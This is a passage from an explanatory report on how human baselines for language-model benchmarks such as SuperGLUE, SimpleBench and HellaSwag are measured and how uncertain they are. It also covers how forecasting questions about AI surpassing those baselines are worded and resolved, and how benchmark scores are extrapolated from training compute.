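For each of the nine tasks, crowdworkers read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples. They needed at least 65% right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could look up the answers and change their own. Those who passed labelled a random sample of up to 500 test examples for about $17 an hour, with five workers per example. Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer, except on one rating task, where they averaged the ratings.

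People scored 87.1 overall, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird, which was then the best system. They did better than both systems on six of the nine tasks. Their largest lead was on the Winograd task, where they scored 95.9% and both systems scored 65.1%. But on the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, both systems beat them by more than 12 points on one of the two measures used.

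The Quora result probably reflects preparation more than understanding. The systems had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs of questions, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels, so the workers had to guess how the original labellers had distinguished similar meanings from identical ones.

They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they looked only at examples on which all five workers agreed, which should exclude many with unclear instructions. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT scored 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. But choosing examples by human agreement also favours people, so this test isn't conclusive on its own. Second, they fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task. Its overall score dropped to 68.5, and its score on the Quora task fell below the human score.

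The human score also depends on who does the labelling. On GLUE's grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the answer key. In an earlier experiment, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3.

Nangia and Bowman reported BigBird's 83.9 as the best score on 24 May 2019. By early July, the best system had passed the human score of 87.1. Much of the discussion of whether people could really do better than 87.1 could only take place after that.

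Wang and colleagues used the same procedure to set human scores for the SuperGLUE tasks that didn't have one yet, but paid workers more and screened them more strictly. Workers could practise on up to 30 examples, earned about $23.75 an hour, and qualified only if they did at least as well as the median worker on the practice examples. Five qualified workers then answered each of 100 test questions per task, or every test question for the Winograd task.

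Wang and colleagues also used human scores to decide which tasks to include. They dropped several candidates because BERT was already ahead of people or too close behind. On one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers scored 84%. SuperGLUE's initial gap of nearly 20 points between people and machines is therefore partly a result of this selection. A forecaster who assumed that language models trailed people by that much in general would have overestimated the gap.

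### SimpleBench's nine people

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that the human score of 83.7% is based on a "small sample of nine participants", and Epoch AI calls the score provisional. The nine people saw only some of the 213 questions, while each model answers all of them.

How far off could the 83.7% be? Suppose each person answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers in all. If every answer were an independent draw with the same chance of being right, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, would be

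√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 79% to 88.5%. An interval calculated like this contains the true average in about 95% of such samples.

The answers aren't independent, though, because each person gave 25 of them and some people are better at these questions than others. If two of the nine were unusually careful readers, 50 answers would be more likely to be right. The size of this effect depends on how much people differ. Among the 19 people who took the Winograd organisers' pronoun test, scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Some of that is chance, which leaves about 7 points of real difference in ability.

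If SimpleBench's participants differ by as much, one person's score on 25 questions would vary by about 7 points because of ability and 7.4 because of luck. These combine to √(7² + 7.4²), or about 10 points. Averaging over nine people divides this by √9, so the standard error would be about 3.4 points. With so few people, the 95% interval would extend 2.3 standard errors on each side of the average instead of two, from about 76% to 91.5%.

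Even this interval may be too narrow. If all nine people answered the same 25 questions, those questions could be easier or harder than the other 188. The interval also covers only random sampling error, so it wouldn't correct for bias if the nine people were, say, better educated or more interested in puzzles than the public.

A wide interval for the human score makes the date when AI surpasses it equally uncertain. If the best AI score rises by one point a month, moving the human score from 79% to 88.5% delays that date by nine and a half months. Claude Fable, which SimpleBench lists at 81.9%, was below the published human score but well within that score's margin of error, so it may already have been better than the average person. The system that passed the published human score in September 2026 may not have been better than the average person.

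The same numbers give a rough probability that a model has passed the true human average. With a standard error of 3.4 points and no other information about how well people do, a model that scores exactly 83.7% has an even chance of being above the true average. At 87%, the chance is a little over 80%, and at 90%, it is about 97%. A model therefore has to beat the published figure by around six points before it is close to certain that it does better than the average person on SimpleBench.

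When the best models still scored below 50%, Philip, who created the benchmark and runs the channel AI Explained, wrote that English-speaking people could score over 90%. That may well be true of a careful person, since the wider interval for even the average score includes 90%. A forecaster who used 90% as the human score would have been predicting a later event than one who used the measured 83.7%.

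### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

By 2023, SuperGLUE's human baseline had fallen to eighth place on its own leaderboard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argued that such rankings did not justify calling natural language understanding (NLU) systems superhuman. They pointed out that when a computer beat the world chess champion, everybody knew which human it had beaten. Language researchers, by contrast, often estimated the "human baseline" loosely and then treated it as an established level.

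One of their complaints is that people and systems took different tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered 100 questions and systems answered the full test. For a set of yes/no questions about short passages, those 100 were 3% of the test. The small sample makes the human score less precise, but it doesn't favour the machines, because a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard.

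Pay is a better reason to think the human scores were too low. Workers on one SuperGLUE reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the pay on another was never published. Systems beat people on both tasks. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have led to careless answers. They also found errors in some answer keys. A person who reasons correctly is marked wrong on those questions, while a system can learn the errors from the training examples.

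They also object that the benchmark scored people by different rules on different tasks. This mostly favoured people. The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten tasks, counting two diagnostic sets that don't enter the overall score. For at least five of those six, the human score was a majority vote. On the word-meaning task, the human score was an average of individuals, and people still scored higher than the best systems.

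SuperGLUE's human score is 100% on two tasks, so no system can beat it. One of these tasks, COPA, asks about causes and effects. A vote that was right only 97% of the time would get 100 out of 100 about once in twenty tries, so 100% may overstate how well people do. The best system in the 2023 comparison scored 99.4% on COPA, which is higher than an earlier human score of 99.0% cited by Sakaguchi and colleagues but lower than SuperGLUE's.

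Human scores can also be too high. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* argues that an earlier comparison had overestimated people and underestimated language models. Declerck and colleagues accept that the flaws they found don't prove people are better, and they write that neither side can claim to be ahead without a properly run comparison.

They propose documenting human tests as carefully as tests of machines. Benchmark makers should train participants well, pay them properly, and report how many took part, how they were recruited and how their answers were combined. They should also publish each person's answers so that anyone could recalculate the human score as an average, a vote or a best performance, as is possible with the 2016 Winograd figures.

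*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, also calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. A standard like this lets a forecaster calculate a margin of error without guessing how many questions each person answered, though it doesn't solve the problem of small samples.

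Larger samples are affordable, at least for short questions. For *SCoRE* (2025), a common-sense benchmark, researchers spent about $10,000 to test 50 undergraduates at Peking University, with ten students answering 60 questions in each of five subject areas. They then excluded anyone who scored more than two standard deviations below the average for their area. This removes people who weren't trying, but it can only raise the human score. If nine students get 90% and one gets 60%, the average is 87%, and excluding the lowest scorer raises it to 90%. Undergraduates at a leading university are also not typical of adults in general.

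### Forecasting with a rough bar

The organisers of the 2016 Winograd contest tested only 21 people to measure human performance. Two thirds were not native English speakers, and nearly all were good at taking tests. Davis and colleagues wrote that such data could not support general conclusions about human ability. They still thought it was enough to set the bar for "near human" performance at 90%, partly because Bender's much larger sample had scored 92%.

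Forecasters can reasonably take this position too. If a question asks when a system will score above 83.7%, they can be scored fairly no matter how many people produced that number, and even if a better sample would have put the average person at 80% or 88%. The margin of error matters only when somebody treats the date a system passes 83.7% as the date AI overtook people.

An error in the human score matters less when AI scores are rising quickly. The best GLUE score rose by 4.5 points in about six weeks in 2019. At that pace, an error of two points in the human score would have moved the date when AI surpassed humans by less than three weeks, which is negligible for most purposes.

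Progress on the original Winograd sentences slowed within the range of published human scores. By November 2019 the best system had beaten the lowest of these scores, but no system in Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 survey had beaten the one Bender published.

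## Wording a question so that it can be settled

Metaculus has twice invited forecasts about a Winograd contest, and it couldn't score them either time. Five months after the 2016 contest, Metaculus asked in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) whether the next one would show significant progress. The 72 forecasters gave this a 33% chance. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in June 2018, so nobody gained or lost points. Three days later, Anthony (2018) asked *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*. The 77 forecasters had a median of 88.7%, and the middle half of their combined forecast lay between 81.7% and 93.0%. This question also resolved as ambiguous, at the end of 2020.

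The reason is almost certainly that neither contest took place. The organiser Charlie Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum, in *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, that the next contest would be in 2018. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the contest's website, the organisers offered it at AAAI 2018, a large AI conference, but cancelled it because too few people wanted to enter. Nuance also stopped sponsoring the contest and withdrew its $25,000 prize. There was therefore no 2018 result to compare with 2016, and no best score for 2019 or 2020.

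Forecasters had some warning that the next contest might not happen, but they couldn't earn points for predicting this. Artificial Detective's *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019), a blog post by a programmer who had planned to enter, says the organisers moved the first contest from October 2015 to February 2016 and then to July. They also changed the rules and the technical format three weeks before postal entries had to arrive.

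The forecasters in 2018 may have judged the technology well. In November 2019, six months before their question closed, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original Winograd sentences, 1.4 points above their median. It could have scored lower in a contest, because the organisers would have used new questions. Kocijan and colleagues mention 60 unpublished schemas that Davis wrote for a contest. Still, Metaculus could have scored all 77 forecasters if the criteria had included one more sentence naming the published Winograd sentences as a fallback.

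### Which test, which scoring rule, which systems

Resolution criteria must specify the version of the test, the threshold, which systems count, who runs the test, where the score must appear, and what happens if the test disappears. One name can cover several versions of a test. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" can mean WSC273, a later 285-sentence set, or the adapted version in GLUE. In Kocijan and colleagues' timeline, a system reached 89.0% on the GLUE version in June 2019, but none passed 85% on WSC273 until November. A question about when AI would score 85% on "the Winograd Schema Challenge" could therefore have resolved to June or November, depending on the version used.

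The scoring rule also matters, because a strict examiner could give credit only when a program gets both sentences of a Winograd pair right. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%. A system that gets 90% of single sentences right would get between 80% and 90% of the pairs, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair. Kocijan and colleagues cite Yanai Elazar and others, who attribute the apparent progress on Winograd schemas partly to "lax evaluation criteria." When Elazar's team tightened the task, the training and the scoring, the models' performance dropped significantly.

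Two questions that look the same can resolve differently if only one has a cost limit. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about the original ARC puzzles, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-2, and resolved to 20 December 2024. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* had the same threshold on the same puzzles but stayed open. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% with a huge amount of computing, and 75.7% within the benchmark's cost limit. That result settles a question with no cost limit but not one with a limit, which may be why only the first question resolved.

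Criteria also have to cover systems built from several models. Metaculus restricted its 2019 SuperGLUE question to "a single language model", so a team that pooled the answers of ten models might not have qualified. Pooling can raise a machine's score for the same reason that a majority vote raises the human score.

### The common-sense clause in "weakly general AI"

About 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. The question's original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set four conditions for a "single unified software system":

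- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd test, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable test where people score at least 90%.
- It passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
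- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" rules out a bundle of separate programs. The same system that plays the game should also be able to explain its answer to a Winograd question.

The common-sense condition on its own was met by 2021, when UNICORN scored 91.3% on WinoGrande. UNICORN had trained on WinoGrande questions, but the condition doesn't forbid this. The SAT condition is stricter, allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The case that RoBERTa met the common-sense condition with its WSC273 score in November 2019 is weaker, because simple word statistics solve some of that test's sentences, which makes the test hardly robust.

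The clause is harder to satisfy when a single system must also meet the other conditions. UNICORN handled only text, so it could neither read an SAT page from an image nor play a video game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI. Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three separate models rather than a single system. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice for the Winograd test, because it scored 88.3% on the original Winograd sentences without fine-tuning. Even GPT-4 got only 87.5% on WinoGrande.

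The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and could very probably score above 90%, but the question was still open in mid-2026 because of its other conditions. Metaculus then gave a median date of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029. Those dates depend heavily on whether somebody bothers to show a general-purpose model learning an old video game, so they are poor evidence about common sense.

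The question is also vague about who decides. It can be settled by a public demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers, who have an interest in the answer. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts the author picks decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, so the vote could come months after that date.

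### 85% on SimpleBench

*In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher* is a market about SimpleBench on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on questions and the price of an answer serves as its probability. When the market opened, the best AI score was 62.4%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's description presents the test as a way to compare AI with people, but the market's threshold is 1.3 points above the human score of 83.7%, or about three more right answers on 213 questions. If the best score rises by a point a month, AI will reach 85% about 40 days after it reaches 83.7%, so if it matches the human score in late November, it won't reach the threshold until the next year.

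The date brackets caused more trouble because their wording conflicted with the creator's rules. In an early version with four traders, Manifold listed the answers as "Before 2026", "Before 2027" and so on up to "Before 2033". In ordinary English, a system that reached 85% in 2025 would make all eight answers true, but under the creator's rules only the earliest would win. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance of success by the end of 2027 and a 65% chance by the end of 2028. Read literally, "Before 2029" has a 65% chance of winning, but under the creator's rules it has a 35% chance, because only success in 2028 would count.

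The early prices did not show which reading traders had in mind, because all eight were between 12% and 14%, close to the 12.5% of an equal split. One trader objected that the options used "Before" instead of "During". The creator replied that Manifold's settings had not allowed year ranges, and another user then changed the answers to plain years.

The early version also had no bracket for 2033, although its deadline was 31 December 2033. If a system had first reached 85% that year, no answer would have won. The later version moved the deadline to 1 January 2033. If no system reaches 85% by then, the market resolves to "Not Applicable" and traders get their money back. Traders therefore can't profit from betting that it will take longer, and the prices are conditional on AI meeting the deadline. Someone who gives 2026 a 15% chance, and the whole period up to the deadline a 60% chance, should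 pay 15/60, or 25%, for "2026".

The rules on proof are loose. They accept a "peer-reviewed paper on arXiv", although arXiv posts papers without peer review. The later version also accepts a leaderboard entry from SimpleBench "or another credible source", which could include a developer's own announcement.

This market resolves to 2026 only if a system reaches 85% before the year ends, so passing the human score in September 2026 is not enough by itself. It is unclear whether Manifold has resolved it.

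### Any simple task at all

Another Manifold market, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, uses no benchmark. It resolves YES if, at the end of 2026, most people can do at least one known task that no large language model can. People get an hour of training from an expert, plus pen and paper. The models get the best prompt anyone can find but no outside tools, and only models that tens of thousands of people can access count.

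This helps because there is no fixed test for developers to train a model on or for an organiser to cancel, and the result doesn't depend on a human score from nine people. The market stood at 66% in mid-2025 and, according to Manifold, at 64% that September, with only 35 traders. An earlier Manifold market with a deadline at the end of 2024, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, had stood at 95%.

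The question is hard to judge, and its creator admits that the set of tasks is "ambiguous in nature". A task probably counts if one suspects that most literate people aged 12 to 70 could do it after an hour of training, but nobody has to test this. One user proposed keeping a password secret, which the creator rejected as a test of gullibility. Another reported that ChatGPT had found two s's in "Blessings", which has three. That doesn't settle the question, because one mistake by one model isn't evidence that every model fails with the best possible prompt.

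A single simple task that every model fails is enough for YES, whereas NO requires a model that can do *any* task that most people can. No finite list of successes proves that, so in practice the creator would have to decide when people had searched long enough for a failure. The two outcomes also don't cover every case. If there are two top models and each fails one simple task that the other can do, neither outcome applies, because no task defeats both models and neither model can do everything. A price of 64% therefore combines a forecast about language models with a guess about how the creator would rule.

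### A model question

The SimpleBench market could have been worded as follows in mid-2025.

> On what date will an AI system first score above 83.7% on SimpleBench?

The question is when an AI system will first score above the published human score on the benchmark. A tie doesn't count. Forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, so the question doesn't need to group dates into brackets.

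> The score must cover every question in the version of SimpleBench in use when this forecasting question opens. SimpleBench's owners may correct or remove up to ten questions. If they change more than ten, the test counts as withdrawn.

Benchmark owners find and correct mistakes, so unless the forecasting question allows for some changes, a single corrected answer could leave it with no valid test. An allowance of ten questions would cover about 5% of the benchmark's 213.

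> The threshold stays at 83.7% even if the owners publish a new human score.

A better sample of people could easily change the human score. If the threshold changed with it, forecasters would have to predict the next human sample as well as AI progress.

> Any automated system counts, whatever it costs to run and whether or not the public can use it. It may combine several models, but the same system must answer every question without human help. Its developers must not have fine-tuned it on SimpleBench questions.

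A cost limit would be just as legitimate if the criteria include it. The ban on fine-tuning excludes specialist models like UNICORN. It covers only deliberate training because outsiders usually can't check whether a few questions accidentally got into a model's training data.

> SimpleBench's owners must run the test with their standard prompt and average the scores from five runs. Scores that developers report themselves do not count.

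A developer could try many prompts and publish the best run. If a system's five runs score 80%, 81%, 82%, 83% and 85%, its best run beats a human score of 84%, but its average of 82.2% does not.

> The date is the day the score first appears on the SimpleBench leaderboard. Forecasters may put any part of their probability on "after 2032 or never".

A model's release, its test and the publication of its score can happen weeks apart, so the criteria must specify which date counts. The last option lets people who expect a long wait forecast that outcome, whereas the Manifold market would only refund them. Under these rules, the question would have resolved in September 2026.

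> If the owners withdraw the test or leave the leaderboard unchanged for a year, the question is settled by whether AI had passed 83.7% as of the last update. Each forecaster is scored on the probability they gave to AI passing 83.7% by that date.

The Winograd questions lacked a clause like this. Suppose the test disappears at the end of 2027 with the best score at 80%, below the threshold. Under the clause, this counts as no crossing by that date. A forecaster whose curve put 40% on a crossing by then gets a Brier score of 0.4², or 0.16, and one who put 90% on it gets 0.81. The forecasts can still be scored even though nobody will ever learn the date of the crossing.

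> Three people, named before the question opens and barred from forecasting on it, settle any dispute by majority vote.

The "weakly general AI" question lets its author choose the other two judges after a dispute begins, when their opinions on the system may already be public. Naming the judges in advance prevents this, and barring them from forecasting keeps them from gaining points from the ruling.

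## Extrapolating from computing power

Forecasters can use past scores and training compute to estimate when AI will surpass human performance. Larger training runs have generally produced better language models, and companies plan these runs and buy the chips for them well in advance. If accuracy rises predictably with compute, forecasters only need to estimate how much compute developers will use each year.

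This approach has worked fairly well for models trained with up to about ten times as much compute as those already tested. It has done worse at predicting when AI will reach the human score, which is usually further off and on a flatter part of the curve.

### Two steps from compute to accuracy

Small language models can stay near chance on a benchmark through several increases in size, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how a larger model will score. Error in predicting the next word falls much more smoothly as models grow. Forecasters therefore usually predict this error from a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, then predict accuracy from the error.

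The error is called the loss. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. The overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. The usual formula for it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. More parameters shrink the second term, and more text shrinks the third. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers train small models and choose the five constants that best fit their losses. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³.

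The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *b* − *a* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

When the loss is high, accuracy is near *b* − *a*, which should be close to chance. As the loss falls, accuracy rises towards *b*, which is usually 100% or just below. The rise is fastest at *L*₀, and *k* sets how steep it is.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted both formulas to small models for several common-sense benchmarks. They measured the loss on each benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. For PIQA, the test about physical objects, they got

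*L* = 0.72 + 405.66/*N*⁰·⁴⁰ + 10.16/*D*⁰·¹⁵

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.46 / (1 + exp(−5.03(*L* − 0.96))).

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.72 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.90, which gives an accuracy of about 81%. The paper's prediction for a real model of that size was off by 0.8 percentage points.

Forecasters who want to compare or average several benchmarks also have to allow for different chance levels. They normalise each score:

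normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance).

Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind presented in 2021, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag and 71.1% on WinoGrande. Random guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 50% on WinoGrande, which has two. If the scores are rescaled so that random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, they become 72% and 42%.

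### A straight line or an S-curve

Suppose three models have normalised scores of 40%, 50% and 60%, and each took ten times as much compute to train as the one before. A straight line fits these points exactly, rising ten points with each tenfold increase. An S-curve also fits them exactly:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405*x*)),

where *x* is the number of tenfold increases since the middle model. The table shows how much more compute than the largest model each curve requires, and how long that would take if training compute grew fourfold a year.

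| Normalised score | Straight line | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 10 times (1.7 years) | 12 times (1.8 years) |
| 90% | 1,000 times (5.0 years) | 26,000 times (7.3 years) |
| 95% | 3,200 times (5.8 years) | 1.8 million times (10.4 years) |

The two forecasts differ by about two months at 70% and by more than four and a half years at 95%. Human scores on common-sense benchmarks tend to be near the top of the range, where the forecasts differ more. The human score on HellaSwag, for example, is 95.6%, or 94% after normalisation.

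The straight line has to fail eventually, since it passes 100% after four more tenfold increases in computing power. But it could easily hold until 80% or 90%, and because scores are noisy, forecasters can't tell where the curve bends until several models are past that point.

### Two forecasts that assumed no better methods

In the 2019 paper that introduced HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues estimated how many hours each model they tested would have needed to train on one RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the time. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of those hours and drew a straight line through the results. The line reached the human score at 10⁹ hours, or more than 100,000 years. Their best model was 48 points below that score, so most of the line lay beyond their data.

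Zellers and colleagues called their estimate of a billion GPU hours rough and made it conditional on there being no "algorithmic or computational improvements". Both kinds of improvement came quickly. In 2021 UNICORN, the fine-tuned system that also did well on WinoGrande, scored 93.9% on HellaSwag, within two points of the human score. Brown and colleagues had estimated that training T5, the model UNICORN is built on, took about 3 × 10²² operations. An RTX 2080 Ti can do about 13 trillion operations a second at standard precision, so a billion hours is up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the card ran at a third of full speed, UNICORN used hundreds of times less compute than the estimate.

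A billion hours on the old card also turned out to be feasible. A company with 25,000 chips, each 20 times as fast, could do the same work in under three months. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten examples in its prompt, 0.3 points below the human score.

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked whether larger models would reach human scores without fine-tuning. They tested Gopher and five smaller models of the same family, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on four benchmarks. They also ran a control in which the model was given the possible answers but not the question. In one Social IQa question, for instance, Tracy pays for everybody on a school trip, and the model has to choose whether Tracy is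 "giving", "selfish" or "very generous". In the control, it has to choose without the description of the trip. If the answers contain no clues about which one is correct, the model should score at chance.

The last column of the table gives their estimate of the size a model would need to match people.

| Benchmark | Chance | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with question | Human score used | Parameters needed |
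| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 95% | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 95% | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 94% | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 84% | over 10¹⁸ |

On HellaSwag, Gopher scored 54 points above chance with the question and 32 points above chance without it. The smallest model was almost at chance without the question, so larger models had become better at spotting correct answers by their wording. A forecaster extrapolating the HellaSwag score was therefore partly extrapolating this skill, which helps a model pass the human score but isn't common sense. On WinoGrande and Social IQa, the wording of the answers was hardly any help.

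The estimates of size came from straight lines fitted to the six raw scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters. For HellaSwag, the line fits the largest models poorly. It rises 14 points with each tenfold increase in size, but scores rose only six points per tenfold increase between the model with 7.1 billion parameters and Gopher, which has 280 billion. A line through only those two models reaches 95% at about 120 trillion parameters, while the line fitted to all six reaches it at 1.4 trillion.

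Li and colleagues concluded that ever-larger models might not reach human scores, at least in the near future, and suggested looking for more efficient methods. The suggestion was good, but the conclusion relied on the weak assumption that parameter count would remain the right quantity to extrapolate. Each of the six models was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, which was far too little for the largest. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase text in proportion to parameters, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. According to a passage from Google's report quoted by Willison (2023), the largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than the largest original PaLM model but used more training compute and did better on reasoning.

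The 7-billion-parameter model that Bhagia and colleagues used to check their PIQA formula scored about 82% on HellaSwag, more than Gopher, with a fortieth of the parameters and about a third of the compute. The number of parameters is even less informative for fine-tuned models. UNICORN, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on Social IQa, close to the score that, according to the line, would take 10¹⁸ parameters.

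The testing method can matter as much as model size. Li and colleagues got HellaSwag scores ranging from 50.8% to 70.5% for one 7-billion-parameter model by changing the prompt format and the rule for choosing an answer. This difference was larger than the one they got from a fivefold increase in parameters.

### Finnveden's projection from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a blog post, is the best-known projection of this kind. It used the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The small models had therefore seen more text than was efficient for their size, which raised their accuracy relative to the largest. A trend based on size would have underestimated large models trained on an efficient amount of text. Finnveden avoided this by plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the loss, then used OpenAI's published formulas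 to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and normalised the scores, guessing that the maximum was about 5% above the human score where one existed. HellaSwag was under passage completion, WinoGrande was with the other Winograd tests, and PIQA was under common sense. Scores in most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 performed roughly as expected from the smaller models' results.

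Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves to the scores. The lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%. The S-curves seemed a better middle estimate but were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the trend so far looked straight and the S-curves were about to flatten.

The post's conclusions about near-maximum scores on these benchmarks were as follows, at about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar:

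- They were at least three tenfold increases in compute away, which would cost around $1 billion. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if the first hundredfold increase had been enough.
- They were more likely than not after five or six tenfold increases, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- Better software, less any shortage of text, might cut this to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over five to ten years might cut it to $1–10 billion.

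The last estimate is up to a thousand times lower than the one before it, although both are for the same scores. Most of the uncertainty about the cost therefore came from guesses about software and hardware, which couldn't be resolved using the benchmark curves.

In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the S-curves. PaLM was on trend for common sense, below trend for passage completion and the Winograd tests, and above trend for SuperGLUE. Its average was almost exactly on trend.

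Finnveden didn't regard this as a clear success. Two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3, so merely matching it may mean the curve was a little too optimistic. The maximum scores were guesses, and the reasons for using S-curves had never been strong. The Chinchilla results had also shown that OpenAI's formulas overstated the compute needed for a given loss, so the same curves now implied earlier dates.

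The last follow-up in Finnveden's series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023) switched to the Chinchilla formula and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was again close to the trend on average, though Finnveden had to rely on a leak for its size. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4's average on those four was on trend. It was on trend for HellaSwag, above it for a set of school science questions, and below it for WinoGrande and a reading test that involves arithmetic.

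Scores on common-sense benchmarks had seemed to move together, but GPT-4's were far apart. Adjusted for random guessing, its 95.3% on HellaSwag becomes 94%, and its 87.5% on WinoGrande becomes 75%. A forecast of the average score would have been about right, but it would have given the wrong date for surpassing human performance on both benchmarks.

From the updated graph, Finnveden estimated that reaching an average of 90% would take about a tenfold increase in compute, and reaching 95% about a thousandfold increase. On the S-curve, 95% would therefore take about 100 times as much compute as 90%.

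### Testing the method on larger models

Researchers can check a method like this without waiting years. In a back-test, they fit the curve to small models only and see how well it predicts the known scores of larger ones.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) extrapolated benchmark scores from computing power, using 36 model sizes from 11 families. It used MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. When an S-curve was used to predict overall scores for models with ten times as much compute as those it was fitted to, the average error was six percentage points. The error grew as the gap in compute widened. Predictions were poor when all the models used for the fit had low scores, since accuracy can rise suddenly.

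How far a six-point error moves the forecast date depends on the slope of the curve. Near the middle of the invented S-curve above, a tenfold increase in compute adds about ten points, so the error moves the date by about a year. Near 90%, a tenfold increase adds fewer than four points, so the same error moves the date by almost three years.

Epoch AI also projected that BIG-Bench scores would pass a human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with about a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶. If compute grew fourfold a year, going from the first amount to the second would take a year and a half. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than the overall score. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some.

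Bhagia and colleagues ran a stricter test, because they controlled both the small models and the large ones. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. The ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. Those two models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and trained on the same mix of data as the ladder.

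The table gives their errors on four common-sense benchmarks. The last column, calculated from their published constants, gives the highest accuracy the formula allows. This is the accuracy when the loss falls to *E*, as it would with unlimited parameters and text.

| Benchmark | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion | Human score | Highest accuracy the formula allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
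| PIQA | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 94.9% | 89% |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 2.1 points | 95.6% | 97% |
| Social IQa | 1.2 points | 1.7 points | 84.4% | 64% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 points | 3.5 points | 88.9% | 93% |

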